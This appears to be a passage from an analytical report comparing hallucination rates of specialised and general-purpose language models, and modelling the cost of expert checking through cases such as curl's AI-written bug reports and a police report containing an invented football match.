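The most quoted medical comparison, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), tested seven general-purpose and four medical models on seven tasks. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones (*p* = 0.012). Alshahrani and Behzad repeat these figures and give the test statistic as 27. There are 28 ways to pair a general-purpose model with a medical one, so a statistic of 27 means the general-purpose model did better in nearly all of them.

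The tasks come from the Med-HALT benchmark. In some, the model has to notice that a question is nonsense or that none of the listed answers is right. In others, it has to recall a paper's title from its PubMed number, an arbitrary identifier that doctors wouldn't know.

Alshahrani and Behzad take the gap as a sign that narrow medical training can cause hallucination, but the comparison cannot show this because the two groups of models also differ in many other ways. An earlier version of the paper compared models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0 with PMC-LLaMA and two 13-billion-parameter models derived from Meta's Llama. The current version includes MedGemma, a newer medical model from Google, which scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. A hospital choosing between these particular models can still use the result, because it doesn't need to know why one makes fewer errors than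 another.

Much the same problem affects *Readable but Not Controllable*, which reports hallucination rates per question for three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Starting point | All questions | MedMCQA exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 61.4% |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 55.7% | 71.1% |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | Llama 7B | 57.3% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general-purpose) | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 22.4% |

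MedMCQA questions have four options, so random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, and two of the medical models did only slightly better. But they were built on base models one or two generations older than Llama 3.1. A fair test of specialised training would have compared Meditron with its own base model, Llama 2 7B.

The same pattern appears in models that read images. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions about CT, MRI and chest X-ray images, ECGs and tissue samples. A quarter of the questions were ordinary, and the rest were designed to mislead the model with the wrong kind of image, a false assumption hidden in the question, or an openly false suggestion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two pairs of similarly sized models.

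| Model | Type | Ordinary questions | False assumption | False suggestion | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | General-purpose | 42.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Medical | 22.8 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General-purpose | 64.8 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma-4B | Medical | 51.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |

The medical models did worse on every kind of image, and the gap was widest on questions with a false assumption. LLaVA-Med got none of those 250 questions right, which suggests that it accepted every false assumption or failed to answer in the required format. MedGemma-4B did moderately well on ordinary questions but accepted almost any false statement in the prompt. If a radiologist asked it about "the fracture" in a normal X-ray, it could easily describe one.

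Cao and Peng see "an illusion of progress" in medical fine-tuning. However, they matched models only by size, comparing MedGemma, from Google's Gemma family, with Qwen. Greater size also seems to make up for much of the lost accuracy, since MedGemma-27B correctly answered 70% of the false-assumption questions and 57.1% of all questions. It still scored below the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B.

### What retrieval adds

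Giving a model the right documents often helps more than training it on the subject. In *K-QA* (2024), models wrote long answers to real patients' medical questions. GPT-3.5 with worked examples and retrieval had the lowest hallucination rate, contradicting about 30 of some 1,500 annotated statements, or 2%. MedAlpaca, a model fine-tuned for medical conversation, gave the least complete answers and had the highest hallucination rate. All of these models are old, and GPT-3.5 was the stronger model to begin with, so the comparison makes medical training look less effective than it is.

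In SciFactCheck, Sonar had the best reference score of all 18 models, 0.451, as expected of a system that searches the web. It also had the lowest share of supported claims on the FActScore version, 0.580, though it did not necessarily write more falsehoods. The checker used only one survey paper, so it would count a true statement that Sonar had found elsewhere as unsupported.

Specialised training and retrieval can work together, but only if the trained model can still use the retrieved text. When Pandit and colleagues supplied the relevant research text, general-purpose models improved much more than medical models at detecting false medical answers. Developers who plan to use retrieval should therefore test whether fine-tuning has made the model worse at using the text it is given.

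### What makers of security models report

Cisco's report on Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct covers 13 benchmarks, none of which measures hallucination. Most of the security tests are multiple-choice, so they measure whether the model picks the right option, but not whether it would invent a vulnerability in a free-text answer or decline to answer when it lacks the information. Weerawardhena and colleagues warn that the model may give factually incorrect responses and recommend additional safeguards.

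Their report also gives a reason to distrust some specialised models' scores. They searched public training sets for benchmark questions and found that Primus-Reasoning, a set of security examples, overlapped with about 75% to 92% of the CTIBench-RCM benchmark, depending on the search method. Primus-Reasoning's makers had disclosed that they built it partly from that benchmark. A model trained on those examples could score well by remembering the answers.

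Dahiya and colleagues publish false positive rates, which are more useful to a buyer. They also describe a separate system that tests websites for flaws, and state that its confirmation step cannot produce false positives "by construction". Elsewhere in the paper, they give that system a false positive rate of "<20%". The confirmation step's fixed rules may well apply the same test every time, but a badly designed test can still confirm a flaw that does not exist.

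Independent tests of these models are rare. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, compared security and telecoms models, including Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, with their general-purpose counterparts. The models had to sort threats to 5G phone networks into six standard categories, such as spoofing and tampering. Across 52 configurations of eight models, the specialised ones had no consistent advantage. Because the test used only six threats, the researchers could read every answer themselves. They found invented content, labels outside the six categories, and answers given when the model should have declined. Six threats are too few to rule out a modest benefit from specialised training.

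### Comparisons that isolate the effect of training

To measure the effect of specialised training, a researcher has to give the same test to a model and to a copy of it that has had the training. A few of the studies come close to doing this.

| Comparison | Before specialised training | After | What else could explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Chem-R, fabricated claims | 34.7% | 22.1% | The checker covers only structural claims |
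| Tulu 2 70B and SciTulu-70B, supported claims | 0.682 | 0.684 | The judge barely agrees with people |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on security data, precision on ATT&CK techniques | 0.28 | 0.24 | Small differences in one test |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Foundation-Sec-8B, accuracy on CTIBench-RCM | 55.8% | 69.2% | Meta and Cisco taught their models to follow instructions in different ways |

In SciFactCheck, the SciTulu pairs best isolate the effect of scientific training. SciTulu's training combined the general instructions used for Tulu 2 with about 70,000 scientific examples, so those examples are the main difference within each pair. The share of supported claims stayed the same. The other pairs differ in more ways. SciLitLLM's training added billions of tokens of textbooks and papers as well as three million general instructions, and S1-Base's training used 170 million scientific papers and a set of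 reasoning examples. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes.

*MedHal* (2025) comes closest to separating the effect of knowing a field from the effect of practising a task, although it tests detecting medical hallucinations rather than avoiding them. Llama 3 8B had an average F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.41 for OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built from it. Training on examples of the detection task raised Llama to 0.90 and OpenBioLLM to 0.67, so the general-purpose model was still the better starting point.

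To test whether specialised training reduces hallucination, researchers could train one copy of a base model on a field's literature and another on the same amount of general text, then give both identical instruction training, including examples of when to decline. Experts would mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. None of these studies did this, probably because it would cost far more than testing existing models. An organisation choosing a model can run a much cheaper comparison by giving a few hundred of its own questions to the specialised model and its base model, with the same documents and the same option to decline, and having its experts compare the answers.

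## What a hallucination costs when experts act on it

A model's errors cost an organisation something even when its experts catch them, because catching them takes time. The errors that experts miss can cost far more. For one output,

*expected cost* = *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*h*,

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance of an error, *d* is the share of errors that the check catches, and *h* is the harm from an error that gets through. A hallucination rate per output estimates only *p*. A buyer who compares two models by that rate alone is assuming that people will check both with equal care.

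### How a better model can do more harm

People may check less carefully as a model improves, so *d* can fall along with *p*. In an invented example, a team uses a model for 1,000 outputs a month, and each missed error takes ten hours to repair. The old model makes an error in 10% of its outputs, and staff spend six minutes checking each output. The new model makes an error in 4%, so staff trust it more and spend two minutes on each.

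| | Old model, full check | New model, quick check | New model, full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an error | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Errors missed | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Hours spent checking | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Hours lost to missed errors | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| Total hours | 200 | 233 | 140 |

The new model makes 60% fewer errors, but the quick check misses twice as many as before, so the total cost rises. The team would have done best to keep checking the way it used to.

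Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If a missed error wasted only two hours, the quick check would take the least total time of the three options, at 73 hours. Lighter checking does the most damage where a single error is very harmful, as in a hospital or a reactor.

The team would also have trouble noticing the problem, because it can count only the errors it catches. That count falls from 90 a month to 20, which looks like a large improvement.

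### Ten experts judge intrusion-detection rules

Measuring whether experts catch errors in practice is harder than measuring how often models make them. *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) studied rules for Snort, a program that raises an alert when network traffic matches a rule. A rule might look for a certain string of bytes in traffic sent to port 22, which is normally used for remote logins.

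The researchers gave 27 general-purpose models the layout of a network and its known vulnerabilities, sometimes with a proof of concept for an attack. They then showed security experts rules written by one of the best models, DeepSeek-R1 70B. For each rule, the experts decided whether they would adopt it and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. If they rejected it, they estimated how much work it would take to fix.

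Ten of the 137 people invited completed the study. Eight were researchers, professors or doctoral students, and four reported only a year of experience with such systems.

Di Filippo and colleagues report that the experts accepted 37.5% of the rules. This is probably 15 of 40 verdicts, since each expert seems to have judged four rules. They also report that participants declined to adopt rules more than 70% of the time, which does not fit the 37.5% figure.

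The experts complained most often that the rules were too general and would raise alerts on harmless traffic. They also found plain errors. One rule watched port 22 for a program that runs on port 2222, and another looked for file-sharing traffic while its alert message described an attack on remote logins. The model saved very little work on rejected rules. The experts rated the effort of fixing them at 4.25 out of 5 on average, and one said an engineer would first have to research the vulnerability from scratch.

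The study counts a rule as hallucinated if it contains a network address that was not in the supplied material, or if its description refers to an unrelated vulnerability or proof of concept. This definition would not cover either of the two errors above. Software can find the faithfulness errors it does cover by comparing text. They affected 2.8% of rules written without proofs of concept and 12.9% of rules written with them, perhaps because models copied example addresses from the attack code. The abstract mentions "logic hallucinations in 12% of cases", but the count in the appendix does not cover errors of logic.

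The researchers removed hallucinated rules before the experts saw any. The study therefore cannot show how often experts would catch an invented address.

The study also cannot show how often the participants' other verdicts were right, because the researchers treated those verdicts as the final measure of quality. A rejected rule might have worked, and an accepted one might have missed the attack. Running each rule against recorded attacks and ordinary traffic would have provided a way to check the verdicts, and one participant asked for that feature.

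Di Filippo and colleagues conclude that experience is critical to spotting flaws. The four most experienced participants rejected 11 of their 16 rules (69%). If the total was 15 acceptances out of 40, the other six participants rejected 14 of 24 (58%), and the difference could easily be chance. Without an answer key, a higher rejection rate might also mean that experienced people are stricter rather than more accurate.

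### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output with less checking than it needs. The Snort study probably makes it look rarer than it is, because the researchers asked participants directly whether each rule was correct, and an analyst with forty alerts waiting gets no such prompt. Participants rated their trust in a system that deployed its own rules at only 2 out of 5 on average, but people who report distrust in a questionnaire may still not check carefully at work. One participant with more than ten years' experience warned that such a system might gradually change how reviewers approach detection.

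Fluent writing may make the problem worse. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues in which readers preferred some incorrect AI-written explanations for their clarity and structure. Preferring an explanation is different from acting on it, and those readers were not security teams checking vulnerability reports. But even someone who checks can miss an error, as Topaz did with an invented reference.

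An employer could measure over-reliance directly by planting known errors among real outputs and counting how many the staff catch. Repeating the count with each new model would show whether *d* was falling. The planted errors would need to resemble the model's own, since staff might spot a crude fake but miss a subtle mistake.

### What checking cost curl

At curl, most of the documented burden was the work of checking vulnerability reports. Stenberg, its lead developer, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-written submissions. By early July, about 5% of the year's reports had described genuine vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15% in earlier years.

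Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. When 5% of reports described a real vulnerability, the team had to read an average of 20 reports to find one, which took 30 to 240 person-hours. At 15%, it took 10 to 80. Some members of the seven-person team had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

Obvious AI slop does not explain the whole decline. Even without it, only about 6% of reports (5 of every 80) would have been genuine. Stenberg also complained of poor reports from people, and suspected that AI had misled many of these people in less obvious ways.

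The curl project stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive to submit made-up ones. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* says the programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019 and paid just over $100,000 in rewards. The number of reports fell at first, but in March it rose above its earlier level, and the reports were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg lists more than two dozen other projects whose developers had noticed the same trend. Better models are therefore a more likely explanation for the improvement than the end of the rewards, although ending them may have driven away some of the worst reporters.

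By October, invented reports were "practically gone", as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop*, but the maintainers had more work than ever. For several days that month, they received about ten new reports a day. Accurate reports also take longer to check, because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. In the cost formula, *p* had fallen, while *c* and the number of outputs had risen.

The curl team responded by asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, starting October 26, so that outsiders could help assess them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). curl's disclosure policy also asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting a long AI-written explanation.

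An Anthropic scanning service sent a batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November. Stenberg did not know which model it used. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug, not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The hallucination rate per finding depends on which claim an evaluator checks. Of 45 findings, 4 (9%) were false as claims that something was wrong with the code, and 40 (89%) were false as claims that the code had a vulnerability. The higher figure somewhat overstates the scanner's error rate, because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability.

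The completely wrong finding was the most dangerous. It described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it reported. The maintainers caught the error, but a project that applied AI-written patches without review would have made its software less secure.

### The football match that never happened

In the West Midlands Police case, people missed an error that they could have checked in about a minute. Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters could not attend the club's football match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on November 6, 2025. The city's safety advisory group, which advises on large public events, had recommended on October 16 that they receive no tickets. After strong public criticism, the group asked the police for a written report and met again on October 24.

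A police report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the chief constable told the official police inspectorate that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee from the force said the false match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

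The chair of a parliamentary committee told the House of Commons that the force had not yet authorised its staff to use Copilot and that nobody cross-checked the information (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

It is unclear how much the invented match affected the decision. The advisory group first recommended the ban eight days before it received the report, and the police briefing that day did not mention the match. But Cooke says the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. The group's chair had also promised "a wholly fresh consideration" on October 24, based on the written report.

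The match is one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists. According to the report, 5,000 Dutch police officers were deployed at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had deployed 1,200. The report also described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of one Maccabi supporter whom others had thrown into a canal. Cooke blames confirmation bias and found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit.

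Copilot may have caused more than one of these errors, because Harris (2026) reports in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* that MPs found further inaccurate evidence from it. Whatever their source, the errors Cooke lists about Amsterdam mostly made Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous. People are probably less likely to check a false statement when it supports what they already believe.

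The affair forced out the chief constable, Craig Guildford. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog, announced that it was investigating Guildford and four others. It alleges that one staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The watchdog had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

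### Documented harm and feared harm

The documented harm at curl is lost time and severe strain on a small team. In Birmingham, a false statement in an official report misinformed the people deciding who could attend a public event, though nobody has shown that they would have decided differently without it.

Other harms are plausible but less well documented. Biomedical papers do cite studies that do not exist, but that alone does not show that a doctor has treated a patient wrongly because of one. Counts of invented package names do not show how many people have installed malware published under them. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reports that police in England and Wales paused the use of AI in court statements because of concerns about accuracy. This precaution against wrongful verdicts does not show that one has occurred.

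However, a lack of documented harm is weak evidence of safety. The invented match was found in a report that journalists, inspectors and MPs examined line by line. Few internal security assessments get that much attention, so similar errors could easily remain in them.

### Which tasks are cheap to check

An answer is easy to check when someone can test it without repeating the work that produced it. A lookup, a calculation or a test run often takes seconds. Checking is harder when the only test is another expert's judgment, when the answer may have left something out, or when the result will not be known for months.

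Many tasks have a cheap check that covers only part of the question.

| Output | Cheap check | What remains expensive |
|---|---|---|
| A past football match | Look it up in a list of fixtures | Whether it says anything about the risk of disorder |
| A software package | Search the registry | Whether the package is safe and suitable |
| A report of a software flaw | Run the code that should trigger it | Whether an attacker could use it, and how serious it is |
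| An intrusion-detection rule | Load it into Snort | Whether it catches the attack without constant false alarms |
| A summary of evidence about a drug | Look up each reference | Whether it is balanced and complete |

Software checks and expert review can give very different results for intrusion-detection rules. In one of Di Filippo and colleagues' test networks, Llama 3.3 70B produced 51 rules, and Snort could read 46 of them. Only about ten of those were readable at the first attempt. Software found the errors in the others and sent them back to the model, so the experts didn't have to. But a rule that Snort can read may still watch the wrong port, and experts rejected most of the readable rules they saw.

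Models can make some checks easier. Stenberg notes that writing code to reproduce a flaw used to be a hard part of a reporter's job and now takes "a prompt or two". Deciding whether the flaw is a vulnerability has not become much easier, and both models and people still often get it wrong.

The police could have quickly searched for the West Ham match, but a quick check helps only if someone does it. An organisation should therefore automate such checks where it can, or make a named person responsible for them, and save its experts' time for questions that software cannot answer.

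### Compared with experts working alone

Experts also make mistakes without AI. Even in curl's better years, before it received large numbers of AI-written reports, about 85% of submissions were not confirmed as vulnerabilities. A fair test would compare experts using the model with the same experts working without it.

Suppose writing a document by hand takes an hour and leaves an error in 2% of documents, while checking a model's draft takes 15 minutes and leaves an error in 3%. If an error wastes ten hours, the expected time per document is 72 minutes by hand and 33 minutes with the model, so the model is worth using even though more errors get through. If an error wastes 100 hours, the expected times are 180 and 195 minutes, so writing by hand is the better choice. The expected times are equal when an error wastes 75 hours.

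These figures are also invented, but a team can estimate its own by timing the work and having a second expert recheck a sample of finished documents. The answer will probably differ between tasks in the same office. A security analyst might sensibly let a model draft a summary that colleagues can correct the next day, but personally write the rule that blocks traffic to a hospital's network.
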